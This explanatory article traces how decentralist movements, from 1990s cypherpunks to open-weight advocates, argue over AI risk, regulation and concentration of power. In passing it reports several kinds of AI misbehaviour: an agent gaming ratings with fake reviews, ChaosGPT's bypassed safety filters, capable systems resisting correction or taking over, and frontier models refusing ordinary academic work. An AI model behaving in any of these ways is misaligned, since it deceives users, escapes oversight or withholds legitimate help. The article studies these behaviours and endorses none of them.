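# How decentralization movements have argued about AI risk and regulation

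## What decentralists fear from AI, and the terms of the debate

In the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), a decentralist is a person or group that makes the dispersal of power a main test of AI policy. Not everyone who fits this description uses the word. Cypherpunks, cryptocurrency developers, libertarians and parts of the open-source software world have all argued this way. Many of them think that control of powerful AI by a few people would be a greater danger than AI that escapes human control, while others fear both. Their opponents in most of these disputes are safety-focused organisations, whose main purpose is to reduce catastrophic risks from AI.

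If a technology is too dangerous to release freely, should one body control it, or should everyone wait? In November 2026 two widely read writers argued over a version of this question. Scott Alexander, an American essayist, defended a fallback plan in which the AI companies that care most about safety build the most powerful systems first, spend their lead on making them safe, and release them just before less careful rivals catch up. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that the plan is equivalent to openly nationalist schemes for winning an AI race, since in both, people who have decided that they are the good side hurry to get there first. In a reply quoted in Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), Alexander wrote that he would prefer a pause that every company and government joins. The blogger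 Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that even the fallback concedes too much. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), he argues that people helping to build something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop.

What people fear from AI depends partly on what they expect it to become, and Buterin describes two schools. One expects a change about as large as the industrial revolution, with plenty left for humans to do, and worries that a small group in one country will decide who shares in it. The other thinks AI able to destroy the world may be less than three years away, and is appalled that companies whose staff believe this keep building it.

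### The terms

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. For example, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) told to raise a shop's customer ratings might learn to write fake reviews. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), researchers at the Center for AI Safety, an American safety-focused organisation, call this sort of failure proxy gaming in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. They fear its extreme forms in systems more intelligent than people.

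Misuse means deliberately using AI to do serious harm, and the system may do exactly what its user asks. A month after OpenAI released GPT-4, someone bypassed its safety filters and set up an agent called ChaosGPT with instructions to "destroy humanity". According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the agent compiled research on nuclear weapons and sent some tweets, but it could not plan far ahead or break into computers.

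Concentration of power means that a few people, firms or governments gain control over others that is hard to check or reverse. A dictatorship, for example, has always needed many willing officials to watch the population. With AI, a much smaller group could do this. Such regimes have often fallen when the dictator died, but under AI surveillance, opponents might no longer have that chance to overthrow them.

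Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. An open-weight model, such as GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, is one whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download, run and modify. People can use a closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, only through its maker's service, so the maker can screen requests and shut accounts. In October 2026 the top eight models on one leading ranking were all closed, with open ones a few months behind, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised a report in MIT Technology Review. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a British government estimate that the gap in hacking ability is four to seven months. With a gap that short, leaving open weights unregulated means allowing anyone to have, within a year, roughly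 what the best laboratories have now.

Regulatory capture means that rules end up serving the firms they should restrain. A licence that only the largest companies can afford would be an example. In July 2026 critics accused Anthropic, the maker of Claude, of wanting to ban open-weight models to protect its own closed ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in *Our position on open-weights models* that the company had never advocated a ban and wanted mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Such accusations combine a claim about motive with a claim about effect. The two need separate evidence, because a rule that people support in good faith can still shut out their rivals.

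### Three meanings of decentralization

People call a system "decentralized" when it runs on many machines, belongs to many owners, or gives many people a say in how it works. Buterin distinguished three kinds of software decentralization in a 2017 text that the Foundation for Economic Education, a libertarian think tank, carries as *What Does Decentralization Really Mean*. "Architectural" decentralization concerns how many physical computers make up a system and how many can break down at once. "Political" decentralization concerns how many people or organisations ultimately control those computers. "Logical" decentralization concerns whether the system looks like a single object, and matters little for AI policy. *The Four Horsemen of Centralization*, an essay from the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), argues for using the word only for the distribution of power, since engineers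 already have terms such as "fault tolerant" for the rest.

Even power needs dividing, because people can own part of a system without having a say over it, or have a say without owning a part. Users of Napster, the music-sharing service, stored the songs on their own computers, but one company ran the index they used to find each other's files. When the company's servers shut down in 2001, the whole service stopped. Conversely, a housing co-operative could keep a single server and let every member vote on what it runs.

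AI systems show the same gaps. A model spread over fifty data centres can still be owned by one company. If the company publishes the weights, many other people will own copies that nobody can take back, but the company alone decided what the model learned, and it alone decides whether there will be a better one.

The Napster example comes from Haseeb Qureshi's *Why Decentralization Isn't as Important as You Think*. Qureshi invests in cryptocurrency firms but is sceptical of decentralization for its own sake. He asks readers to imagine that Bitcoin secretly runs on one database belonging to a man in Canada. Nearly everything about it would be the same, except that the police could one day make him turn it off. Qureshi therefore considers the question "is it decentralized?" empty until somebody says which risk they want to remove. He also thinks the first steps towards decentralization achieve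 almost nothing, much as a barrel keeps leaking until someone plugs every hole.

### The core argument

With AI, the risk decentralists have in mind is that someone will seize or abuse the one place from which a few people can control everything. Most versions of their case come down to this:

1. Control of powerful AI gives power over people.
2. Those who hold such power tend to abuse it or lose it.
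3. Safety rules favour a few licensed holders.
4. So the rules can add more danger than they remove.

The claim that control of AI gives power over people is empirical, and a mild form of it already holds. Gladstein (2026), in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, describes a dissident who plans a protest with the help of a chatbot. If she uses a closed model, the company can read her questions, a government can demand them and a spy can steal them. Running an open-weight model on her own laptop keeps them there. Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, adds that closed models generally require a credit card from a trusted bank, which excludes billions of people. The strong form of the claim, that AI will also let rulers do without soldiers, officials and workers, is still a forecast. Both forms assume that somebody controls the AI, which people who worry about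 misalignment doubt.

The claim that holders of such power abuse or lose it is also an empirical generalisation, mostly from political history, and how well it carries over depends on how much courts, competitors and voters still constrain the holder. There are also more technical arguments for the "lose it" half. In July 2026 a large group of companies signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter on Microsoft's website. It argues that outsiders can breach or misuse closed models, that such models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a handful of them creates single points of failure. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, cites an incident that OpenAI disclosed the same month. It involved models that OpenAI was testing internally for hacking ability, and did not involve open weights.

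Whether safety rules favour a few holders is also an empirical question, but it has to be answered separately for each rule. Hendrycks and colleagues recommended that providers offer the most dangerous capabilities only through controlled cloud services and check who their customers are, and that developers show that a model poses minimal risk before publishing it. Each of these measures leaves the provider in possession of the model. The testing that Amodei favours would burden small developers less because it would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, but it could still determine who may publish a more capable model.

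The conclusion that a rule can add more danger than it removes depends on comparing the extra risk of tyranny or corporate domination with the reduced risk of, say, an engineered plague. That comparison is partly a matter of estimates and partly a value judgement about which outcome is worse. The claim is modest because it requires only that some rules have this effect. Buterin has made a similar point about campaigning. He thinks large political efforts on AI safety could lead to authoritarian outcomes or a global backlash, according to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's Push on AI Safety*.

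### The opposing argument

Many people in safety-focused organisations start from the same facts about power and arrive somewhere else:

1. Some harms need only one careless or malicious actor.
2. The more people hold a powerful model, the likelier it is that one of them is careless or malicious.
3. Nobody can recall a model after its release, and against some attacks defence comes too late.
4. So wide access can add more danger than it removes.

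Hendrycks and colleagues use the cult Aum Shinrikyo as an example of a malicious actor. Its members released a nerve agent in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800. Their example of a careless actor is a research team that publishes a biology model in the hope of saving lives. Even if ninety-nine of a hundred teams with such a model think publishing it is unwise, it becomes public if the hundredth publishes it.

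The chance of a catastrophe rises with the number of people able to cause one. If each of *n* people has an independent chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens, and expect AI assistants to raise the figure by orders of magnitude. If *p* is one in a million, a value chosen purely for illustration, the chance of a catastrophe is about 3 per cent with 30,000 people and about 95 per cent with three million. This calculation leaves out any improvement in defence and treats everyone as equally able to do harm, so it illustrates how the risk grows but does not estimate its actual size.

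The least disputed of these premises is that release is irreversible. Even the signatories of the open-weights letter grant that developers cannot control weights once they are published and that modified versions are hard to trace. Newsroom America notes that researchers have also found it surprisingly easy to retrain a safe open model to comply with harmful requests.

The main dispute is over whether broad access to capable models helps defenders more than attackers. Writers on the subject call this the offence-defence balance, meaning how easy it is to do harm with a technology compared with preventing that harm. The companies behind the letter hold that defenders against AI-assisted hackers need models as capable as the attackers', and that more people looking for flaws will find more of them. Amodei thinks it at least as likely that broad access helps attackers more. His main example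 is biology, where he fears that someone with a capable model could quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years even at the pace of the American vaccine programme during COVID-19. The question is empirical, and the answer may be different for software and viruses.

Misalignment complicates the debate because it can cause harm that no one intends. If no one can control a sufficiently capable system, it matters less whether a careful company or a reckless one switches it on, and distributing copies would not help either. Some people therefore oppose both entrusting such a system to one holder and releasing it freely, and want everyone to wait before building one.

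Each side accepts part of the other's argument. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that governments trying to restrict AI to a trusted minority could easily overcorrect and open the way to an entrenched totalitarian regime. Safety researchers have since studied how a small group might use AI to seize power.

### The groups, and their quarrels

Cypherpunks, whose movement began around 1992, seek privacy and freedom through cryptography. The extropians of the same decade were transhumanists who favoured technological progress and spontaneous order, which arises without a planner. Cryptocurrency developers build networks that no single party should be able to switch off. Libertarians distrust state licensing in general, including for AI. Effective accelerationists (e/acc) want technology to advance as fast as possible with little central steering, whereas Buterin's defensive accelerationism (d/acc)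 would speed up technologies that protect people without centralizing power. Open-source developers want models they can inspect, change and run themselves.

These groups often disagree with each other, and their alliances are odd. The open-weights letter was signed by Mozilla, Coinbase and the volunteer-founded research group EleutherAI, but also by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, companies whose size many decentralists regard as the problem. Tim Scott (2026), in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, objects from the left that the industry's "open" and "safe" camps lead to the same future. Four days after the open-weights letter, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and other employees of frontier AI companies signed a different letter, with 1,324 signatories according to the count in Willison (2026). It asked the government to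 help develop tools to "deliberately pace" frontier AI, as Axios reported in *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

Some people belong to both sides. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) wants the state to halt frontier development, fearing that AI could improve itself until nobody can contain it. The ban would exempt open-weight models, which danielms considers too weak to start that process. The author works for a company that serves open-weight models and says so in the first line.

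## The cypherpunk and extropian mailing lists, 1988 to 2008

The two sides overlapped before the dispute over AI policy began. In the 1990s, people who would later warn about misaligned AI and people who would later design digital currencies argued with each other on the cypherpunk and extropian email lists.

### Two lists and their manifestos

Timothy May, a physicist who had retired early from Intel, wrote *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* (May, 1992) in mid-1988 and handed it out that year at a cryptography conference and a gathering of hackers. He read it aloud at the first cypherpunk meeting in September 1992 and emailed it to the group's new list in November. May predicted that two people would soon be able to do business over a network without either learning the other's legal name, and that reputations would matter more than credit ratings. He also predicted that governments would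 find it harder to tax, regulate and keep secrets. He conceded that criminals would benefit too, and foresaw markets in stolen secrets and assassinations, but he did not expect this to halt the technology. In the *Cyphernomicon*, the FAQ he compiled for the list in 1994, he explained that he had imitated the *Communist Manifesto* for ironic reasons.

Eric Hughes's *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto*, from March 1993, gave a gentler account of the same programme. Hughes defined privacy as the power to choose what one reveals to the world, and told cypherpunks to defend it by writing software. He reasoned that nobody can destroy software or shut down a system that is spread widely enough. But he thought privacy needed a social contract as well as code, because it extends only as far as other people cooperate.

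The extropians had broader ambitions, including longer lives and greater intelligence. Max More, a British-born philosopher, co-founded their magazine *Extropy* in 1988, and the email list followed in 1991. The last of the five headings in the 1993 version of his "Extropian Principles" was "spontaneous order". In his 1998 revision, More replaced that heading with "open society" and wrote that extropians favoured the decentralization of power.

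Several people posted to both lists. Hal Finney had written much of the second version of PGP, a free encryption program, and Nick Szabo had coined the term "smart contract" for an agreement that software enforces. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, announced a design for digital money called b-money on the cypherpunks list in 1998. The economist Robin Hanson was an early extropian, and More's magazine published his scheme for betting on scientific questions. Eliezer Yudkowsky joined the extropians as a teenager. The philosopher Nick Bostrom posted to the extropian list in the mid-1990s, which he acknowledged in 2023 when he apologised for a racist message he had sent.

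Their later work covered both digital currency and AI risk. The Bitcoin paper of October 2008 cites Dai's b-money, and Finney received the first bitcoins sent to another person. Yudkowsky co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first organisations to work on misalignment, and Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the subject to a wide public. Dai contributed to both fields. After b-money, he developed ideas in decision theory on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky started. However, belonging to the same list is weak evidence that people held the same opinions. The cypherpunk list had about 500 to 700 subscribers by 1994, most of whom never wrote about AI risk, and in the late 1990s Yudkowsky himself wanted superhuman AI as soon as possible.

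### Hayek's argument, and software as a market

More's "spontaneous order" came from the economist Friedrich Hayek. In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), Hayek asked how an economy can make good use of knowledge that no single person has in full. A shipper knows which boat is leaving half empty, and a foreman knows which machine is about to fail. Much of this knowledge would be out of date by the time it reached a planner, and some of it nobody could write down. Hayek answered that prices carry the information people need. If a tin mine closes, or someone finds a new use for tin, the price goes up and thousands of users make do with less, though hardly any of them know the cause.

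Mark Miller and Eric Drexler applied this to computers in three 1988 papers. They called their proposal "agoric", after the *agora*, the Greek marketplace. An ordinary operating system works like a central planner, with one program deciding which tasks get the processor and how much memory each may use. Under the agoric scheme, programs would bid for processor time in an auction and pay rent for memory. A program could earn the money by selling services to other programs, such as sorting a list, and one that nobody wanted to pay for would lose its storage. A rule that no program may access another's internal data would serve as a form of property rights. Programmers know best what extra memory is worth to their own programs, so the bids could use knowledge that the central scheduler lacks.

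Hayek's argument explains why dispersed decisions can be efficient, but it does not show that they are safe. Prices leave out harm to people outside the deal, such as the victims of an engineered plague. The argument also depends on how much knowledge a planner with very capable AI could collect. Followers of Hayek would reply that people discover much of what they know only by trading, so a planner could not collect it beforehand.

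Drexler had already given a different reason to worry about central control in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He wrote that governments had always needed people as workers, and warned that advanced AI and manufacturing could end that need. This is an early version of a fear now common among decentralists, that AI will mean rulers no longer need the people they govern.

### The fight over encryption

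American law in the early 1990s classified strong encryption software as a munition, and exporting it without a licence was a crime. Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released PGP for free in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. Meanwhile, MIT Press printed the whole source code as a book. Export rules did not cover books, so anyone abroad could buy a copy and scan it.

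In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls to which the government would keep a spare key. Each chip had a unique key, and two federal agencies would each hold half of it. With every call the chip sent a block of data containing the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's key. Police with a warrant could obtain both halves and unlock it. Cypherpunks objected that the government was building a single store of keys that a spy could steal or a later administration could abuse. Hanson, writing as an economist, asked whether wiretaps were worth what it would cost to preserve them. The best-known technical criticism came from Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, who showed in 1994 that the receiving chip checked the data block with only a 16-bit checksum. About one random forgery in 65,536 would pass, so a user could keep trying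 until the chip accepted a fake, then encrypt calls that the government could not unlock with its spare key. Few people bought the chip, and the government abandoned it.

Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the export rules in court. He wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle, but the State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence. In 1996 a federal judge ruled in *Bernstein v. United States* that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech under the First Amendment. Three years later a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed, two to one, that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on publication. The panel stressed that its ruling was narrow and did not cover all software.

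The victory was less complete than its reputation suggests. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's decision so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before they reached a decision. Another appeals court held that year, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that the government's interest in regulating what code does could outweigh that protection. By then the cypherpunks had powerful allies in software companies and banks, which wanted strong encryption for online trade, so it is hard to say how much of the result was due to the courts.

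### From source code to model weights

Supporters of open-weight models often cite this history, and some of it applies to AI. Published weights are as hard to recall as PGP was. A national ban does not bind foreign developers, so it may mostly weaken the country that passes it. The US government has also tried export controls again. In January 2025, in its last week, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The rule exempted published weights, and the Trump administration rescinded it that May.

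The speech argument is weaker for model weights. Bernstein wrote Snuffle line by line, and another cryptographer could read it to learn his idea. A training process sets a model's billions of weights, and nobody can learn much from reading them. They are more like the machine-readable form of a program, which the *Bernstein* panel did not rule on. A developer can still argue that publishing weights communicates scientific results to people who will study them, but a court would also have to consider what the model can do.

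Encryption mostly protects whoever uses it, though it can also hide a crime, as May foresaw. Unlike encryption, a capable AI model can help someone design an attack as well as a defence.

The third difference is who can produce the technology. In 1993 a good mathematician with a home computer could write encryption software, so Hughes could reasonably treat the whole activity as beyond control. Training a frontier model takes huge data centres that only a few companies can afford, so a government will be able to find where the next one is trained or contact the company training it.

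### Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008

In November and December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on their shared blog, *Overcoming Bias*, about how AI would gain power. Yudkowsky thought one project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world, perhaps within days or weeks. Hanson thought growth might be very fast but expected many people and firms to share in it.

Yudkowsky's main argument was that an AI able to improve its own design would be a new kind of process. He compared it to the nuclear reactor that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. In such a reactor, each splitting atom sets off an average of *k* others. If *k* is below one, the reaction dies out after a total of 1/(1 − *k*) splits, which is ten if *k* is 0.9 and a hundred if it is 0.99. If *k* is above one, the reaction keeps growing until something stops it. In Fermi's reactor *k* was about 1.0006, and the output doubled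 every two minutes. Yudkowsky argued that if each improvement an AI makes to itself leads to more than one further improvement of the same size, its ability would grow in a similar way, and a small difference between two projects could become enormous. He also pointed to evolution, where fairly modest changes to the brains of our ape ancestors produced a species that could travel to the moon.

Hanson preferred to reason from economic history. He estimated that the human economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years among foragers, every thousand years among farmers, and every fifteen years under industry. Growth had sped up about 250-fold and then nearly 70-fold. Another jump in that range would make the economy double every three to twelve weeks. But no single farm or factory had taken over the world in the earlier transitions, because inventions leaked, rivals copied them, and everyone had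 to trade for most of what they needed. Hanson thought intelligence also consists largely of many small pieces of knowledge, which no single team would find alone.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether the past is a guide at all. Hanson complained that Yudkowsky relied on abstractions that nobody had tested against familiar cases. Yudkowsky replied that the familiar cases contain nothing that rewrites its own intelligence. Hanson also had a political worry. If people believe that the first to build a technology will win everything, he wrote, they will treat its development as total war and justify almost any means. Buterin raised a similar objection in 2026 to a safety-minded company racing ahead.

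If Hanson was right, dispersal can protect people. Many owners would have AI of roughly similar strength, and could defend themselves, band together against an aggressor, or take their business elsewhere. OpenAI's founders relied on some form of this assumption when they promised openness in 2015, and so have the builders of crypto networks that train AI models. If Yudkowsky was right, it would hardly matter after the leap how many people owned weaker systems, because the outcome would depend on the goals of the leading one. Dispersal before the leap could even make an accident more likely, because more groups could set off the leap unintentionally.

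So far the evidence is mixed. Several companies have stayed close together at the frontier, at enormous expense, which fits Hanson's picture. But general training methods have produced a wide range of skills without anyone assembling them piece by piece, as Yudkowsky would have expected. How much a lead matters also depends on how fast ability grows. A project 90 days ahead would be about twice as capable as its rival if ability doubled every twelve weeks, and nearly twenty times as capable if it doubled every three weeks.

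Bostrom had called Yudkowsky's possible end point a "singleton", meaning a world in which one agency makes the decisions at the highest level, and he thought it could be good or bad. *Blockchain Defenses Against the Singleton* (Cannon, 2024) uses the word for any centralized power and calls singletons the greatest threat to humanity's future. Lincoln Cannon, himself a transhumanist, wants to divide authority further under the rule of law, with blockchains (shared ledgers that no single party controls) as a testing ground. He concedes that he does not know the details, and his defence would have to be in place before any singleton had a decisive lead.

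### AI and encryption, December 2026

By late 2026 AI had started to find weaknesses in the mathematics that the cypherpunks relied on. Much of the internet's encryption depends on problems that a powerful quantum computer could solve, such as factoring very large numbers, so governments and companies had already begun moving to "post-quantum" methods based on other problems. On 2 December the White House's cyber office (ONCD), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA urged operators of national security systems to switch faster. A researcher quoted in Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* called the NSA's warning "quite rare".

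Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws had always been there and did not affect the new American post-quantum standards. The companies restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods, and promised more safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

It is less clear what the NSA asked for. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request, Anthropic as early as October (carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). They also said the NSA was considering security clearances for such work, limits on what commercial users could do, and a right to see important findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these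 would be formal rules or who would enforce them. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) describes a directive that would also cut off academics, and notes that the agency's legal authority is unclear. The NSA disputed reports that it had requested a pause (Barrett, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, 2026).

VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, gives the government's side. The companies had told officials that they had not cracked encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power, and intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the work. VandeHei likens the NSA's unpublicised scrutiny of unreleased models to a secret regulatory regime, but approves of how it handled this case. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also thinks the government is right to decide who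 sees such research and when.

Cryptographers were much more critical. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts that researchers should be careful about when they disclose a flaw, but opposes slowing the search for flaws, because people trust a cipher only after many experts have failed to break it. Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Christopher Soghoian, a security researcher who used to work for the American Civil Liberties Union, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research instead: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026), written for a Washington technology think tank, warns that limits on finding vulnerabilities could leave Americans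 more exposed.

The fiercest response came from Paul Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan. In *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, Grubbs (2026) grants that the safety concerns are legitimate but fears that the NSA could end independent research in cryptography "all in the name of AI safety". He says the agency has wanted this at various times for half a century. Colleagues had told him that frontier models were refusing ordinary academic work they would have helped with weeks earlier.

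The NSA's record adds to the distrust. In *The New Crypto Wars*, Hinchcliffe (2026) describes Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that became an American standard in 2006. The next year, two researchers showed that anyone who knew a secret relationship between its parameters could predict its output. The standards body dropped it in 2014, after leaks about the NSA's efforts to weaken commercial encryption. But Hinchcliffe also reports that in October 2026 Anthropic reconstructed how the NSA had generated some long-suspected numbers in another standard, which made deliberate sabotage there less plausible.

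The case for a pause is that an attacker can use a mathematical weakness at once, while replacing the world's encryption takes years. Mowshowitz (2026) remarks in *AI #197* that some of AI's new abilities could have terrifying consequences, especially if closed American models did not have a large lead. But a pause helps only if others do not find the same weaknesses first. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to new encryption in the first half of 2027, and most organisations will presumably take longer. Some estimates cited by Reuters put Chinese models only 90 days behind. If those are right, a pause would stop helping before the repairs were done, unless the attacks need more computing power than rivals can spare. Two companies found weaknesses independently, which also suggests that a third could.

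*Bernstein* would give Grubbs's colleagues limited help. The case concerned a person's right to publish his own code, and it does not give anyone a right to use a company's model or to make the company continue its research. In the 1990s the government had to deal with thousands of programmers, a university press and the courts, but if the reports are correct, in 2026 it could halt much of the leading work by asking three companies to stop.

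## OpenAI's founding promise of openness, 2015

In 2015, seven years after Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate, technologists who took AI risk seriously founded OpenAI on an assumption close to Hanson's. They hoped that if many people had AI of similar strength, nobody could use it to dominate the rest.

In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible. If it was going to happen anyway, he wanted someone other than Google to get there first. Google had bought DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory in London, the year before. In June Altman proposed building the first general AI and using it for individual empowerment, "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". But in the same email he proposed that a foundation own the technology and that five people, including himself,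 Musk and Bill Gates, decide how to use it in unclear cases. Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it made these messages public, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them.

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself on 11 December as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges. It said it would encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. It also said AI should be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", according to the copy of the announcement Conn (2015) posted that day in *OpenAI Announced*. The version now on OpenAI's website omits "safely". The word probably disappeared early, since a critic quoted the sentence without it six days after the announcement.

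Musk, who co-chaired OpenAI with Altman, told the journalist Steven Levy that many AIs were probably better than a few. Levy asked whether OpenAI would also be empowering a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that most people are good and together contain the bad ones, and he expected many AIs to do the same. If a single dominant AI malfunctioned or fell into the wrong hands, he said, nothing could counteract it. In March 2016, Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, wrote in draft answers for a magazine's fact-checker that many agents could keep a bad actor in check if they had "about the same capabilities". The argument also depends on attackers not having a strong advantage over defenders.

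### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander's critique, *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), opens with a parable about people in 1920 who fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb. They invent a bomb that anyone can build from car parts and send the instructions to every household, although a small mistake in assembly destroys half the planet.

Alexander begins by imagining a race between Dr. Good, who will test an AI for as long as safety requires, and Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first. Because testing takes time, Dr. Good can win only if he starts far enough ahead, for instance because the best researchers have joined his team. If he publishes his discoveries, Dr. Amoral can download them and skip the tests, so the most careless person determines how fast AI is developed. The fallback plan that Alexander defended in 2026 would give Dr. Good the head start he loses by publishing.

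How much this matters depends on how fast AI improves. If progress is slow, many AIs of similar strength will probably exist, and people will have time to adjust them. The main worry is then who controls them, and Alexander agreed that OpenAI's approach makes most sense in that case. But he feared a "hard takeoff", the kind of sudden leap Yudkowsky had described, in which an AI might be as clever as a cow on 1 January and have proved the Riemann hypothesis by 1 February. Like Yudkowsky, he pointed to evolution, which took twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears and only tens of thousands more to get to nuclear weapons. Once the basic design works, going further might take little more than extra computing power, and everyone having owned an AI in January would not help.

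Alexander also objected that people discussing Dr. Evil were assuming somebody could control the AI. Computers do what people tell them, which is often not what people meant. If Google Maps directs a driver over a cliff, Google fixes the program, but a system more capable than its makers might resist the fix. Developers therefore need to test early, weaker versions thoroughly, and if they publish those versions, someone else can skip this step.

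Finally, he doubted that the dangers OpenAI wanted to prevent were bad enough to justify the risk, and he preferred even Google ruling the world to human extinction. He pointed out that Microsoft once seemed about to take over computing, but competitors overtook it. He also argued that the poor would get AI too, because software is cheap to copy. He expected a government to step in before a company became more powerful than the state, unless the company's AI improved too quickly for anyone to react, which would again be a hard takeoff.

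Let *p* be the probability that AI develops fast or is hard to control, *H* the extra harm that openness does in that case, and *B* the harm that it prevents otherwise. Openness is worthwhile only if (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than *pH*. If *H* is a hundred times *B*, openness becomes a bad bet once *p* exceeds about 1 per cent. The result depends heavily on the ratio of *H* to *B*, which a decentralist would dispute. Alexander relied on the government to restrain a monopolist, and pointed out that the United States had mostly not exploited its brief nuclear monopoly. People who remembered the Clipper chip were less inclined to trust the government with that role. If a permanent dictatorship is nearly as bad as extinction, *B* is much larger than he allowed.

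### Which kinds of openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Nick Bostrom (2016) distinguished kinds of openness that this exchange had treated as one: openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He expected more openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term, since people can use existing knowledge and software without depleting them.

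The long-term effects are harder to judge. Openness probably makes advanced AI arrive sooner. That could be good for people alive today, who might otherwise die before they benefit, but future generations have more at stake in whether it arrives safely. Openness also makes it harder for a small group to keep the benefits to itself. But sharing code and science could bring the leading projects closer together just before the most dangerous step. A project with a year's lead can spend some of it on safety, while one with a week's lead would lose its place by pausing. Bostrom thought openness about safety measures and goals was plausibly good for both present and future generations. This suggests a laboratory could publish its safety research and keep its most powerful designs secret.

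Krakovna's *Clopen AI* (2016) noted that safety researchers disagreed about this. The essay *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argued that a credible rival made DeepMind more dangerous by creating a race, and that publishing results would help other rivals who might care less about safety. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard, by contrast, wanted open-source AI and public opposition to large secret projects. His *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) replied to Alexander that the first human-level AI would need large-scale computing. If so, Dr. Amoral could not build it merely by downloading the plans. Hibbard was right about the scale, but his argument holds only if developers keep the trained weights private. Once they publish the weights, other people can skip training, the most expensive step.

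### What the founders wrote in private

On 2 January 2016, three weeks after the launch, Musk forwarded to his colleagues an email from someone who had recommended Alexander's essay and asked for counter-arguments. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, offered none and wrote that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He said "open" meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but "it's totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup".

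The plan was not entirely secret. Brockman conceded in his draft answers to the fact-checker that OpenAI might hold back a dangerous technology, and in the charter it published in April 2018, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. But Sutskever's definition of "open" leaves out a crucial part of what Altman had told Levy. Someone who uses a free chatbot benefits from AI, but cannot use the chatbot to check the company that runs it, because the company can switch it off.

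The founders also feared each other. By 2017 they had found that they needed far more computing power than they had planned. Sutskever explained that a large cluster of computers had once let a laboratory run more experiments but not a bigger one at the same speed, so universities could keep up with Google. Researchers had since learned to combine hundreds of processors in a single experiment, and the smallest competitive cluster was now 10 to 100 times larger. He wanted OpenAI to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", even though the laboratory had hoped nobody would get too far ahead.

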